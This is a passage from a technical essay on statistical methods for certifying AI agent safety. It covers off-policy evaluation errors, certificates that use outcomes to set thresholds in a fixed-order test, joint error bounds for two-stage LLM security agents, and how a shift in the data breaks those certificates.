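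Rhee's explanation is incomplete. A prediction based on a patient's condition before treatment doesn't depend on which drugs they receive, so subtracting it should lower the value of both policies equally and leave the difference unchanged. The estimate may have moved because fitted Q-evaluation hadn't adjusted properly for severity, or because training on the new reward produced a different policy. The adjusted reward also omits the standard reward's extra terms for death and near-complete recovery, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from removing prognosis. The original positive result clearly wasn't reliable.

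Blinding alone would not have removed the error, because a researcher who chose the reward with the deterioration penalty before seeing any outcomes, and never changed it, would have obtained the same +0.0101. Correcting for the 14 rewards Rhee tried wouldn't have removed it either. Dividing the permitted 5% error among them would rule out the standard result but not the stronger one. The stronger result also passed a check on how powerful an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain it away, because that check doesn't test how the reward is defined.

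The effective sample size was 0.21% of the log, far below the 10% that Rhee uses as the minimum for reliable weighting. A researcher following Rubin's advice might have stopped there. Switching to a method without weights avoids the enormous numbers, but the method still has to predict how patients would respond to treatments that doctors almost never gave them. Capping the weights at 10 and combining them with a model gave an estimate that differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, about eight times the improvement Rhee was trying to measure. A plan should therefore specify whether poor overlap ends the evaluation or only rules out one method.

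A negative control could test for the same error directly. The researcher would replace each patient's outcome with the prognosis predicted before treatment, which no drug can change, and rerun the evaluation. The equivalent in an agent log would be a risk score calculated from the task description before the agent acts. Rhee's six-step checklist includes adjusting the reward, but Rhee acknowledges that the checklist came out of this analysis and that nobody has yet validated it on other data.

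### Certificates that use outcomes to set thresholds

An evaluator can sometimes use the outcomes to choose a setting without losing the guarantee. Haroon and Fleming (2026) do this in *Certified Safety Curation* when selecting safe examples from a log to train a new policy. They first learn a safety score from comparisons of short clips, then keep only the recorded runs with high scores. They certify that at most 25% of the runs kept are unsafe, where a run is unsafe if its total cost exceeded a set budget.

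Haroon and Fleming fix the score and a list of possible thresholds before drawing a random sample of 200 runs and learning which were unsafe. They start with the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of runs, and test whether more than 25% of those could be unsafe. If the test rules this out, they move to the next threshold, which keeps more runs. They stop at the first threshold that fails and certify the last one that passed. About 30 of the 200 sampled runs will fall in the top 15%, and by a binomial calculation the first test passes only if no more than four of them are unsafe.

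Each test has a permitted error of 10%, which doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds. The procedure can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first threshold that breaks the 25% limit, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Later thresholds can't add to this chance, because the procedure reaches them only if it has already made that mistake.

The same method could help an evaluator decide how much of an agent's behaviour to certify. In the worked example, the plan could list three groups in order: read-only runs, then read-only and file-editing runs, then all runs. Their upper bounds are 0.40%, 0.65% and 1.64%. If the limit were 1.5%, the third group would exceed it, so the evaluator would certify only the second group, which excludes deployments. Each bound would keep its full 95% confidence level, provided the evaluator fixed the order without seeing the harms.

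If even the strictest threshold fails, Haroon and Fleming refuse a certificate and use a conservative selection labeled uncertified. In their main results, four of fifteen tasks received certificates. Policies trained on the selected runs stayed within the cost budget on twelve tasks, so most of the refusals didn't lead to an unsafe policy. The certificate covers only the training runs, so the policy's safety needs a separate test.

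The 10% error rate is the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate, not the chance that an issued certificate is false. If every threshold in a log breaks the limit, the procedure will still issue a certificate up to 10% of the time, and all of those certificates will be false. Each task's guarantee is separate, so across fifteen such logs the chance of at least one false certificate could reach about 79%.

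A joint guarantee must cover several decisions at once. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. At each stage, the agent produces a set of possible answers, and labelled data determine how large the set must be to contain the right one often enough. To limit the chance of any mistake across the two stages to 10%, the operator can allow 5% at each.

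| | Training-set certificate | Security-agent certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before calibration | score, list and order of thresholds, limit on unsafe runs, permitted error | total permitted error and its division between stages |
| Set using outcomes | which threshold on the list to use | threshold for each stage's set of answers |
| What keeps it valid | tests in a fixed order | a separate error allowance for each stage |
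| When refused | if the strictest threshold fails | no refusal step, but a small audit gives a weaker bound |
| Scope | separate for each task and repetition | joint across the stages of one decision |

Dividing the error this way is cautious because both stages may fail on the same inputs. If each fails on 5% of inputs and an audit proves that they fail together on at least 1%, the chance of any failure is at most 9%. Proving the overlap takes data, and when the audit was too small, Li's bound was worse than the simple 10%. When the audit was large enough, auditing both stages together made the bound 13.7% tighter, while combining separate certificates for the two stages made it only 0.6% tighter on average.

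The calculation is easy to get wrong with three stages. Suppose all three fail on the same 5% of inputs. Adding the failure rates gives 15%, and subtracting the overlap for each of the three pairs gives zero, although the true rate is 5%. Li's method subtracts only as many overlaps as it needs to connect the stages, two in this case, and gets 5%. Li proves that the bound remains valid when the data determine which pairs to use, but the experiments cover only two stages.

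The choice of labels also affected how much the stages seemed to overlap. In the first set of labels, the first stage's category determined which answers the second could give, so a mistake in the first caused a mistake in the second, and the measured correlation between their failures was close to 1. When Li gave the second stage an independent classification task, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.78. An operator who used the first set of labels would have overestimated the overlap.

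Neither method can protect a certificate from a change in the data. On the data they were calibrated for, Li's two-stage agents produced sets that contained the right answers 92.7% of the time on average, above the 90% target. When Li used a classifier calibrated on one data set to label traffic from another, its sets never contained the right answer in any of the 12 tests, even where its single best guess was correct for 78% of the traffic. Almost all of the sets were empty, which an operator could notice without knowing the right answers. A bound on an agent's harm rate has no such visible sign of failure, so a company has to check whether new tasks resemble the logged ones.
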